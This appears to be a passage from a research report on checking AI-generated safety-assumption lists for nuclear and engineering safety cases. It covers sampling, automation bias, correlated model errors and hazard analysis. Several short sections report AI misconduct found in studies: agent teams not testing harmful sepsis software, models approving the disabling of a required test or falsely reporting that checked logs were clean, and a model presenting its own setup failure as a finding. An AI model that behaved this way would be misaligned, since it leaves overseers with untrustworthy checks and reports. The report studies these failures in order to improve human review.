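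Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for a company that sells review software, warn against reading low elusion as high recall. In their example, a collection of 500,000 documents contains about 10,000 relevant ones. The software selects 8,500 documents and rejects the other 491,500. Reviewers read 1,500 of the rejected documents and find ten relevant ones, so elusion is 0.67 percent. At that rate, the software has rejected about 3,290 relevant documents, and recall is 67 percent. Because the estimate is based on only ten relevant documents, the interval for recall runs from 41 to 83 percent.

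The same test works on an assumptions list if the tool logged each piece of text it processed. Suppose the 2,000 entries came from 1,800 of the 24,000 pieces, and the tool found nothing in the other 22,200. An engineer reads 300 of these at random, about 150 pages, and finds one assumption in each of three pieces. At that rate of 1 percent, about 220 assumptions are missing from the list, with an interval of roughly 45 to 640. If all 300 pieces had been clean, by the rule of three the elusion rate could still be as high as 1 percent, or about 220 missing assumptions.

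The elusion test takes about seven and a half hours instead of 27, but it leaves out the 1,800 pieces that produced an entry. If the tool listed two of the three assumptions in a paragraph, the test would not reveal the third. *Beyond Single Bugs* suggests that a model is likely to stop early in crowded passages like this. The test also misses anything lost when software converted the pages to text. A sample of whole pages covers both gaps, so it should be the main measure, with the elusion test as a quick way to check more of the rejected text.

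Lawyers can also accept a less complete search. Ahmadia and colleagues reject any fixed recall target, such as 75 or 80 percent, because American court rules require a reasonable search proportionate to the lawsuit. A safety case has no such allowance. At 99 percent recall, the missing 1 percent could still include the flood level on which the backup generators depend.

### Assumptions that no document states

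All four methods look for assumptions that appear somewhere in the documents. They don't look for implicit assumptions, which have contributed to some of the best-known engineering failures. *Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems* (Harel, Aßmann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Mars Climate Orbiter, lost in 1999 because interacting pieces of software used different units of measurement, although the design assumed they would use the same ones. Software written by AI adds more implicit assumptions. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) examined 180 pieces of AI-generated code and found at least two unstated assumptions in every task, and 3.8 on average.

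Searching the text can't show that a list of implicit assumptions is complete, because the text doesn't determine what the complete list would be. *HiddenLens* defines the hidden assumptions of a software requirement as everything a competent architect would have to assume to implement it, apart from what it states. That list depends on the architect and has no natural end, since every pump relies on gravity and a supply of electricity. Harel and colleagues point out that many hidden assumptions are harmless or even useful, because they keep a design simple, and that discussing each one takes time. The aim is to find the ones that could be false and would matter if they were.

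Reviewers are poorly placed to notice them. Harel and colleagues observe that an expert who studies a diagram may be drawn into checking whether what it shows is correct, and overlook that something is missing altogether. They propose three ways to prompt the search:

- **Compare the design with outside knowledge.** Textbooks, standards, accident reports and the documents of similar systems show what such a design normally has to deal with. A topic that they all cover and the project never mentions deserves a question.
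- **Question the structure of the design.** If a model of the plant gives a valve two states, open and closed, somebody should ask what happens while it is moving. If a traffic model separates road users from stationary obstacles, somebody should ask about a house on the back of a truck.
- **Read the explanations people have had to give.** A trouble report that someone closed because "everything worked as expected" shows that a user expected something else.

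Harel and colleagues acknowledge that a large system would generate too many of these questions to ask them all. A team has to choose which ones to ask, for example by starting with the equipment that the safety case relies on.

In a small experiment, specific questions drew out information that a general request had missed. Harel and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the equations of a pendulum and then for the assumptions behind them. It listed thirteen, including small swings and no friction, but left out that the pivot stays fixed and that the pendulum moves in a single plane. When asked about those two points directly, it answered correctly and agreed that both belonged in the list. The researchers turned each omission into a standing question for other systems, such as "Which points in this configuration are fixed in space?" A plant operator could do the same with accidents. After Überlingen,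 an obvious question is how many people must be on duty for a procedure to work.

*HiddenLens* automates part of this for software requirements and reports 81 percent precision and 78 percent recall, against 41 and 53 percent for a keyword method. The recall figure means less than it would for stated assumptions, because it is measured against a reference list, written with a language model's help, of 847 assumptions behind 312 requirements. An assumption that neither the model nor the annotators identified doesn't count as missed. The tool begins by picking out up to four underspecified words in each sentence, such as "quickly", although the paper says that no linguistic signal marks a missing assumption. For example, "Operators will start the standby pump within 30 minutes" contains no vague word, but it may depend on the pump room being lit and free of steam.

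Current models can help a good deal with this work. In *Toward Methods and Tools for Critical Examination of Disparate Systems*, Marron and Harel (2026) propose that engineers study videos of other machines, identify the unstated conditions each one depends on, and apply the answers to their own design. They compared their own observations with those of ChatGPT 6 and Claude Opus 5.5. The models typically raised 10 to 20 points per video. For a robot that kills weeds with a laser, one model raised the question of how the robot could check its own work, since heat damage in a plant shows only after a delay. For delivery drones, models raised the question of how the software would determine that the ground was dry.

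Marron and Harel judged all of the models' points relevant, including some that people had missed at first. The models also missed things that people noticed, even with detailed written guidance. This was partly because the models looked at frames about a second apart and overlooked brief events until someone told them to look more closely. These are early results from a few videos, without counts of what each side missed, but they support using both people and models.

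A team can record which questions it asked, which systems they concerned and who answered them, so that a later reviewer can see which questions the team missed. No team can measure what share of its implicit assumptions it has found.

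## How human and AI checkers miss errors

Experiments on doctors, pilots and people searching images suggest that an engineer will miss some of the bad entries in a sample, although the sampling arithmetic assumes that the engineer recognises them all. People are more likely to accept a wrong answer when it comes from a machine, and more likely to overlook errors when errors are rare. Both effects apply when someone checks an AI-made list that contains few errors.

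### Leaning on the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), on AI in nuclear safety review, distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias causes. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows a wrong answer despite contrary evidence, for example by approving the standby pump entry even though the staffing condition is visible on the page. In an error of omission, the reviewer overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it.

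*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, along with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
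|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An engineer checking an assumption would probably do better than the radiologists, because the engineer can settle most questions by checking the source, whereas rating a mammogram takes judgement. But experience alone did not keep the radiologists from making errors.

AI explanations may not help much either. Stein cites a large randomised study in which accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased advice still left accuracy 9.1 points below the baseline, which was not a statistically significant improvement. A checker's intention to resist false advice is also weak protection. In flight simulators, pilots who had said they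 would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert did so anyway.

Similar problems appear when experts use language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong. Human checking still removes many errors. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in the notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent.

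People also defer to AI more when its answers are harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. That is a reason to show each entry beside the page it cites, because an engineer who has to find revision C of a report before reading page 3-17 will be more tempted to trust the tool.

### Missing what is rare

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), in which people searched cluttered images for tools, a task resembling airport baggage screening. The participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to give up each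 search sooner.

An engineer comparing two sentences has more time and a clearer task, so these percentages are only a rough guide. But a similar effect can build up over months of document review. Stein describes "learned carelessness", in which people come to accept a reliable aid's output with little scrutiny because errors are rare.

A better tool would still leave fewer errors in the list, even if the checker missed a larger share of them. If 10 percent of entries are bad and the checker misses 16 percent of those, 1.6 percent of all entries are undetected errors after a full check. If 1 percent are bad and the checker misses 30 percent of those, the figure is 0.3 percent. However, a clean result from the second checker is weaker evidence than it looks, because that checker misses 30 percent of the bad entries.

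### Correcting the bound

Suppose the engineer notices a share s of the bad entries they read. If a share p of the list is bad, each random check now reveals an error with probability s × p instead of p. The upper bound after n clean checks comes from

(1 − s × p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) ÷ s

Dividing the old bound by s, the share of bad entries the checker notices, corrects for missed errors. For an engineer who notices 80 percent of bad entries, the bound after 100 clean checks rises from 2.95 percent to about 3.7 percent (2.95 ÷ 0.8). In the list of 2,000, up to 72 entries could be bad instead of 57.

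| Share of bad entries noticed | Upper bound after 100 clean checks | Clean checks needed for a 3% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0% | 99 |
| 80% | 3.7% | 124 |
| 50% | 5.9% | 199 |
| 20% | 14.8% | 498 |

The last row corresponds roughly to the inexperienced radiologists.

Checking more entries compensates only for chance lapses. An engineer who doesn't realise that night staffing matters may approve every entry that omits a staffing condition, whether the sample contains 100 entries or 500. A second person with different experience would help more than a larger sample.

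### How an AI's list can narrow the search

An engineer who begins with an AI's list may also stop looking for things that the list lacks. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper from March 2026, models this effect for hazard analysis. It assumes that an engineer working alone finds 85 percent of the safety issues and the AI finds 65 percent. When the engineer reviews the AI's list, four effects reduce their ability to find the rest:

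| Effect | Assumed share that remains |
|---|---|
| The AI's categories limit which issues the engineer thinks of | 80% of the possible issues |
| Checking the AI's items uses up effort | 30% of the effort |
| The engineer doubts findings that the AI did not make | 70% of those findings |
| Managers shorten the schedule because the AI was fast | 60% of the time |

Siddique multiplies these shares, which leaves the engineer with about a tenth of their normal ability to find what the AI missed. The engineer therefore adds only three percentage points:

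0.65 + 0.35 × 0.85 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.68

In the model, the engineer and the AI together find 68 percent of the issues, compared with 85 percent for the engineer alone. If the engineer instead completes an analysis first and then asks the AI to look for gaps, they find 90 percent.

The paper has no data on safety engineers. Siddique describes the values as illustrative and calls for experiments to measure them. The paper also assumes that the values can be multiplied. An engineer who spends 30 percent of the usual effort on an independent search might find well over 30 percent of the usual issues, since people tend to find the obvious ones first.

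Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent or not directly comparable. According to the paper, reviewing an AI's list does no harm if the AI finds at least 74 percent of the issues, but the paper's formula puts that threshold at 84 percent. The paper gives 88 percent for people and AI who work separately and then combine their results, but that figure is based on three engineers, while the 68 percent is based on one. With one engineer, the formula for separate work gives 84 percent, slightly less than for the engineer alone.

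The 90 percent figure applies only if the engineer keeps the full time for the first analysis. If managers also cut that time by 40 percent, the same formula gives about 67 percent, which is no better than starting from the AI's list. Changing the order of work may achieve little unless managers also protect the time for it. For an assumptions list, this is a reason to have the engineer read the random pages without seeing the tool's output, and to keep the 27 hours for that reading in the schedule.

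### Invented references in a government report

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on a computer system used to enforce welfare rules. The report cited works that did not exist. In a letter to the finance department that September, Deloitte (2025) said its staff had given AI tools the list of sources and the draft citations, and had used the tools to complete and format the citations. It said they had also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case.

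Two of the invented works were books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a real law professor. In correspondence released by DEWR (2025), a journalist lists five pages that cite one of them. The journalist also points out that a real article by Terry Carney appeared under the wrong title. The report had cited the article to support a point about system design, although Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare.

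*Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law, noticed the errors when he came across a book supposedly by Crawford. He had never heard of it, and its title was outside her field. A reader unfamiliar with her work would have had little reason to be suspicious, much as an engineer new to gas-cooled reactors might accept an invented emergency cooling system.

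Deloitte said in its September letter that staff had been trained to check AI output against source materials, and that their review had corrected some errors but not all. But in an apology to DEWR on 14 October, Deloitte's chief executive wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It is therefore unclear whether careful reviewers missed the invented references or nobody checked them properly. Either way, looking up every reference in a library catalogue would probably have exposed the invented books.

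Before that apology, Deloitte completed a fuller review under its chief risk officer and sent DEWR a corrected report on 26 September, saying the findings and recommendations had not changed. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte also refunded more than A$97,000 from a contract originally worth about A$440,000. The corrected report needed further corrections, dated 3 February 2026 on DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page, which does not describe them.

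A similar problem arose in October 2026 with a Deloitte study for Western Australia. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes invented references and wrong totals in the study, including costs that added up to A$659 million but appeared as A$399 million. It is unclear whether AI caused the wrong totals, but a simple program could have caught them.

### What a second AI checker adds

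An AI is useful as a second checker to the extent that it catches errors the first checker misses. Suppose a list has 100 bad entries, the engineer misses 20 of them, and an AI checker would also miss 20. If their misses are unrelated, the AI will catch about 16 of the engineer's 20 and leave about four. If the AI misses half of the engineer's 20 because the same wording misled both checkers, ten will remain.

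The easiest way to check a model's review is to run the same model again. This catches occasional slips, but not errors the model makes every time. A different model should catch more, though models from different companies also share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when their designs and developers differed.

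Checkers can also miss the same error because they read the same faulty input. If converting a scan to text turns 28 °C into 23 °C, every model that reads the text will approve the wrong number. The second checker should therefore work from the page image where possible.

The team should also give the second model only the entry, the cited page and the project's glossary, because the first model's explanation might bias its answer. Epoch AI, a research group, found in November 2026 that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is another reason to use a different model. A narrow question is probably safer than "Is this entry correct?" For example, the team could ask the model to quote every condition in the source that the entry leaves out, so that the engineer can verify the answer.

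None of the studies here tested that arrangement on assumptions, so a team should try it on entries with known errors before relying on it. Until then, the team can use the AI checker's warnings to add entries to the engineer's check, but it shouldn't drop any planned entry because the AI checker approved it. The engineer should also record a verdict before seeing the AI checker's, since its approval can cause automation bias just as the first AI's answer can.

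### Why more agents may check less

Some tools divide the work among several AI agents, which can leave nobody checking the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager agent divided a programming job among eight others. In one task, the agents had to write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both.

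With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The difference was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 but only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. How well a model performs when working alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

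Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, discover that it was harmful, or try to fix it once they had. These differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task, but explained the gap on the news task less clearly. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. The most reliable remedy was to write a safety specification and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it.

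Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and building software differs from checking documents. But an assumptions review could easily divide its work in the same way, with one agent checking numbers, another checking conditions and a third merging duplicates. Each agent might do its job correctly, yet none might notice that two reports give different times for starting the standby pump. One agent, or preferably a person, should be responsible for checking the whole list and be able to reopen any entry.

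Large groups can also pressure a checker. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested whether a model would approve disabling a required software test. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 22 percent of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43 to 48 percent when four or more teammates backed the request. In another test, models had to check the work of sixteen teammates for misconduct. Argon wrongly reported that all was well in 6 percent of runs, while Astra and Sol checked all sixteen logs every time. Software can guard against improper approvals by preventing agents from changing the rules, and against false reports by recording which pages the checker opened.

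Human teams have a similar weakness. Stein cites an experiment in which teams did no better than individuals at responding to problems an automated system had failed to flag. Adding a second reviewer may therefore help little if each reviewer assumes the other has read the source.

### Arrangements that help

For conclusions that affect safety, Stein recommends that a qualified reviewer form an initial judgement before seeing the AI's output. When the output is a list of assumptions, the software can open the page cited for an entry and hide the entry itself. The engineer writes down the assumption with its numbers and conditions, then reveals the entry and compares the two. An engineer who has just written "provided that two are on shift" is likely to notice if the entry omits that condition.

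The evidence for this method is indirect. Siddique cites a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that made people think for themselves significantly reduced their over-reliance on AI. None of the studies here tested the method on engineering documents. The method also takes longer, so a team might reserve it for the 400 entries that bear on safety claims. If it added three minutes to each check, those entries would take about 53 hours instead of 33.

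Planting errors in documents can measure and improve checking. Stein recommends periodic blind tests with planted errors, and notes that exposing pilots to automation failures in training works better than only warning them about such failures. In visual search experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again.

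Suppose the team mixes 30 planted errors into the 100 randomly chosen entries and the engineer catches 24 of them. The best estimate of s is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 61 to 92 percent. If the engineer finds nothing wrong with the real entries, the bound should allow for uncertainty in both results. Calculating each limit at 97.5 percent gives 3.6 ÷ 0.61, or about 5.9 percent. Even if the engineer had caught all 30, the bound would be about 4.1 percent.

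Like planted assumptions, planted errors such as a dropped condition or a changed unit should be as hard to spot as real ones. Planting them makes errors more common than usual, so the result applies to that session and may not hold for later checks without planted errors. The team should tell the engineer beforehand that the sample contains planted errors, and remove all of them from the list afterwards. The unaltered entries test for the opposite fault, which *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) calls "unwarranted rejection" of AI tools.

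The tool could also colour each entry by its confidence. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a planned trial of such signals with 50 physicians. The trial was still recruiting in March 2026. Until results are available, engineers should not use the colours to decide which entries to skip.

The evidence for limiting session length dates from the 1940s, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Checking assumptions is more varied than watching a pointer, so a team cannot use this experiment to set an exact time limit. But 100 checks at five minutes each take more than eight hours, which is too much for one sitting. The team can spread planted errors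 through each session and shorten the sessions if the engineer misses more of them towards the end.

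## What the engineer must decide before the list supports a safety claim

Checking an entry against its source shows only whether the documents state the assumption. A competent engineer must still decide whether the assumption is true, whether it applies to the present design, and what would happen if it were false, often using information from outside the document that states it. For example, an AI tool could have copied the chemical company's judgement that its catalyst was inert, with the right page number, and the entry would have passed every check.

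### Seven decisions about one entry

The standby pump entry reads "Operators start the standby pump within 30 minutes if two are on shift", and it matches its source. But the 30 minutes in the cooling analysis could have come from an older plant.

The engineer first determines what the entry means. The 30 minutes could start when the main pump fails or when the alarm sounds, and could end when somebody presses a switch or when the water reaches full flow. Two pages before the quoted line, the analysis defines the period as the time from the pump's failure to full flow. For a temperature or a pressure, the engineer would also ask whether the number is a safety limit or an operating range, which Everstar's tool had trouble telling apart.

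Second, the engineer must decide whether the assumption is valid for the present design. At the older plant, operators started the pump from the control room, and the 30-minute figure came from timed drills. At the new plant, somebody has to walk to the pump room and open a valve by hand. The drills timed a different task, so the engineer has no evidence yet that 30 minutes is achievable here.

Next, the engineer looks for conflicts with other entries. The emergency procedure's figure of 20 minutes is consistent with this entry because it counts from the alarm, which sounds ten minutes after the pump fails. The staffing plan does conflict with the entry, because it puts only one operator on the night shift. A search for "standby pump" would not find that plan, which never mentions the pump, so the engineer has to know that staffing plans exist and think to check one.

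Fourth, the engineer must determine what would happen if the assumption were false. Suppose the cooling loop normally runs at 40 °C, warms by 1 °C a minute once the flow stops, and damages equipment at 80 °C. The operators have 40 minutes, ten more than the analysis assumes, and no automatic system takes over if they are late. The margin also depends on another entry, the 28 °C limit on intake water. If the intake reached 33 °C and the loop started 5 °C warmer, the operators would have only 35 minutes.

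The engineer can seldom tell any of this from the wording of an entry. Siddique gives the example of a robot whose arm moves unexpectedly. The severity is low in a supervised assembly cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of an elderly person with dementia.

The engineer then decides what evidence would be enough. The obvious choice is timed drills at the new plant, held at night and with all the other alarms that would sound at the same time, since Boeing's simulator test left such warnings out. If operators restore the flow within 40 minutes of the failure in all ten of ten drills, their true rate of missing that limit could still be as high as 26 percent, by the formula for a clean sample. The drill times are more informative, because ten drills that took 20 to 25 minutes would be much more reassuring than ten that took 35 to 39. The engineer might also ask for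 a pump that starts automatically, so that the design no longer needs the assumption.

The owner should be somebody who can keep the assumption true. Here that is the operations manager, who decides how many people work at night, rather than the analyst who copied the figure. (Whoever signs the safety case has separate legal duties.)

Finally, the engineer names the events that should reopen the entry, such as a change to night staffing or the alarm setting, a drill that takes more than 30 minutes, or intake water above 28 °C. A yearly review alone is weaker because staffing could change the day after the review.

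The engineer doesn't accept this entry and leaves it open in the register. Until somebody resolves the staffing conflict and runs the drills, the safety case can't include the claim that operators will restore cooling in time. Another engineer might reasonably ask for different evidence. Siddique points out that five experienced engineers who analyse the same system will draw five different fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine). The register should include the reasons for each decision, so that a later reader can tell a disagreement from an oversight.

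### What the team may use the list for

Some uses of the list need far less work than this, because the reader will check an entry before relying on it.

| Permitted use | Checks needed first | What protects the project from an error |
|---|---|---|
| Search aid | Automatic checks of quotations and locations | The reader opens the source |
| Prompt for a review meeting | The automatic checks and a random sample of entries | Engineers discuss each entry before acting on it |
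| Input to the register | A source check and all seven decisions for every entry that goes in | The checks themselves, since later users may not open the source |
| Evidence that the register is complete | All of these, plus a log that covers every piece of text, a blind reading of random pages and a search for implicit assumptions | Very little, since nobody can see what is missing |

Much of the nuclear industry's current use of AI is close to the first row. *Nuclear Industry Use of AI* (Slider and Voelsing, 2025) describes hundreds of uses across plant departments, many of them for finding the right information, with a person validating the output and making the decision.

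Completeness is the hardest claim for the list to support because it concerns the assumptions that are not on the list. An engineer can add entries to the register one at a time and hold back any that are doubtful, but a single unlisted assumption makes a claim of completeness false. If the engineer finds 80 assumptions in the random pages and the tool listed all 80, the tool's miss rate could still be as high as 3.7 percent. At that rate, a list of 2,000 correct entries would leave out about 76 stated assumptions, and any missing implicit assumptions would add to that number. The list can help to show that the search was thorough, but it can't prove that nothing is missing.

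The team should write the permitted use on the list itself. Otherwise, someone could later copy a list approved as a search aid into a safety case, where it would look the same as a list an engineer had reviewed.

### Whether the saving survives

If the seven decisions take six minutes per entry, all 2,000 entries take 200 hours. The engineer has to make these decisions however the team compiled the list, so a fair comparison of methods for compiling it includes this time for each method.

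The table compares the hours needed for a hand-compiled list and an AI-made list, assuming three minutes to read a page and five to check an entry against its source. In the "sorted" columns, the engineer spends a minute on each entry deciding whether it bears on a safety claim, then reviews the 400 that do and a random 100 of the others.

| Work, in hours | By hand, all entries | AI, all entries | By hand, sorted | AI, sorted |
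|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the documents and listing assumptions | 600 | – | 600 | – |
| Sorting by consequence | – | – | 33 | 33 |
| Checking entries against sources | – | 167 | – | 42 |
| Reading 540 random pages for omissions | – | 27 | – | 27 |
| Making the seven decisions | 200 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 800 | 394 | 683 | 152 |

The tool saves about 400 hours if the engineer reviews everything and about 530 with sorting. These figures leave out the time to prepare the documents, run the tool and correct its errors. They also leave out the time to check the hand-made list, which would contain mistakes too.

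Six minutes may be enough for a storeroom temperature, but it is far too short for the standby pump. If each of the 400 safety-related entries takes an hour instead of six minutes, every total rises by 360 hours. With sorting, the AI route then takes 512 hours, compared with 1,043 by hand. The tool still saves 531 hours, but that is 51 percent of the work instead of 78 percent. Siddique reports that some vendors and consultants claim reductions of 60 to 80 percent in certification effort. Such reductions are believable for compiling a list, but much less so for a job that consists mostly of engineering decisions.

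The saving disappears if the project needs the fullest evidence of completeness. At the earlier estimate of 90 percent recall, about 220 assumptions are missing, and finding them could mean reading the other 11,460 pages, which takes 573 hours. With six-minute decisions, the sorted AI route then takes 725 hours, slightly more than the 683 by hand. The benefit is that the team gets two searches instead of one.

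The table also leaves out the value of what people learn from reading the documents. Somebody who has spent 600 hours reading them is more likely to remember that the night shift has only one operator.

### Plant changes at American reactors

American nuclear plants make similar judgements under 10 CFR 50.59, the rule that determines whether a plant needs the NRC's approval before it changes its equipment or procedures. In *Automating 50.59s with AI (and some other Engineering tasks too)*, a presentation to the NRC, Fox assessed how far AI could do this work. Fox is chief executive of Nuclearn, whose AI products are in use at more than 65 reactors.

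Engineers first decide whether the rule applies to a change, then screen the change to see whether it needs a full evaluation. If it does, they carry out the evaluation.

| Stage | Relative number | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for AI | Fox's assessment of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | 100 | Easy | Moderate | Achievable, deployable today |
| Screening | 10 | Moderate | Easier | Achievable, deployable today |
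| Evaluation | 1 | Difficult | Difficult | Possible, but hard to bring to engineers' level of rigour |

Simply asking a good model was not enough, even for screening. Fox asked Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, to screen a case in which a plant had not performed a scheduled test of its turbine valves. The answer looked professional, but it used four screening questions where, according to Fox, the industry's guidance has two, and it mixed up criteria from different stages. Nuclearn's own system divides the work into narrow tasks and makes more than 80 separate language model calls for the applicability stage alone.

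People find applicability easy to judge partly because they already know which other regulations might govern a change and which version of a document is current. Full evaluation needs even more outside knowledge. In Fox's example of a change to the method for calculating neutron exposure, the answers depended on a chain of technical documents, a precedent from another plant and knowledge of that plant's licence. The engineer who thought of checking the staffing plan used the same kind of outside knowledge.

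On the final slide about the system, Fox answers "Maybe" to whether its technical rigour is satisfactory and "Definitely" to whether it speeds up engineering research. That is a modest claim from someone who sells the product. However, the slides give no error rates, even for the "achievable" stages, and current models are much stronger than Opus 4.1.

### Hazard analyses by AI and by engineers

Hazard analysis calls for much the same judgement as the engineer's decision about consequences. In one common method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers go through a process part by part and ask what would happen if, for example, the flow were too high or too low. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) tested four models and found that only 19 to 37 percent of their scenarios made sense. Gemini produced the most scenarios, 34 per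 worksheet, of which about 21 would be invalid even at the 37 percent rate. A worksheet from the cheapest model cost about one cent, so nearly all the expense would be the engineer's time to sort good scenarios from bad. The safeguards the models proposed were mostly procedures, and each procedure adds an assumption about what operators will do.

Other comparisons found similar weaknesses. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini each do two kinds of analysis on their own. Neither model considered the system as a whole or followed up its earlier answers. Siddique cites a study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT-4 identified. Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, compared AI-written safety requirements and hazard analyses with those of experienced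 engineers, and concluded that the models could support engineers but not replace them. Better instructions help up to a point. In The Chemical Engineer's *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room*, a week of adjustments dramatically improved a HAZOP tool, but it still occasionally proposed failures that were not credible.

The largest comparison used real analyses from car projects. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases in which a car produces drive force that nobody asked for. Under the car industry's safety standard, engineers rate how often a situation arises, how badly it could hurt people and how easily the driver could avoid harm. A fixed table converts these ratings into a safety level from A to D, or into "QM", which requires only ordinary quality management.

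The nine models, which included GPT-5.5, were good at naming the people at risk but bad at describing how the hazard develops, where the best score was 0.20 out of 1. In one example, the model left out that the road was downhill and that the next car was 33 metres ahead. The scenario as printed gives the distance but not the slope, so the models may have lost some marks for omitting details they never received.

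The models also assigned safety levels poorly, with some too high and others too low. Their best F1 score, averaged equally over the levels, was 0.26, compared with 0.17 for a few simple rules without AI. For a car already slowing down with a pedestrian or cyclist 33 metres ahead, the engineers chose level B and a model chose D, apparently because it did not account for the time the driver had to react. Setting the level too low is more dangerous. On average, the models gave the QM rating to 14.9 percent of the cases that needed a safety level, and to 41 percent when the prompt told them to write out their reasoning first.

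This makes it risky for a team to have a model sort its assumptions by consequence. At the 14.9 percent rate, about 60 of the 400 safety-related entries would be placed in the group that nobody plans to check in full. A random sample of 100 from that group would probably contain three or four of them. That would likely expose the problem, but the engineer would then have to sort the list again. It is safer to let a model add entries to the set the engineer checks in full than to let it remove them.

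Disagreement among experts explains only part of the models' poor results. Two engineers reviewed each *SAFARI* case and agreed on about 90 percent of the annotations, but the models' best accuracy on safety levels was 53 percent. The engineers were reviewing existing answers, though, which probably raised their agreement.

### The case for lighter review

Most of these tests used outdated models, and the newest are much better. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that Claude Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in places, but that its unevenness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that the abilities they track are also becoming harder to measure. AI has surpassed people on more and more benchmarks, so a review process designed around GPT-4o's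 mistakes could waste a lot of engineers' time.

Experts make serious mistakes too. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) audited a hazard analysis that a highly educated and experienced team had spent several years on for a government sponsor. The team had not addressed 57 of the 70 items in the method's standard and had fully addressed none. The auditors blamed the lack of training, an experienced facilitator and a plan. The audit doesn't show how common such failures are, because the standard came out only in March 2025, too late to guide most of the work, and the sponsor was already unhappy with the project. But a current model could probably have worked through a 70-item checklist and reported most of the gaps. A fair test of AI would compare it with engineers as they actually work, including those who are badly prepared.

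The best evidence on the newest models comes from outside engineering. Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. The models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that called for judgement. Comparing an entry with its source is closer to a clearly defined task, while deciding which of 2,000 assumptions matter most is closer to an open-ended one.

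In that round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and assumed that the text limit it had set for them was adequate. The limit was too low for some runs to finish, and 22 percent returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra did not question the limit when the results looked odd, and it presented the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

An engineering team could also follow Epoch's practice and relax its review by handing over one decision at a time to the AI. Hong and colleagues treat a score of 65 percent as a failed task, because a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. But they dropped the task of making a basic chart from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. A model that is usually right is good enough for charts, because a person can see a bad one and ask for another, but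 it isn't good enough for flood limits.

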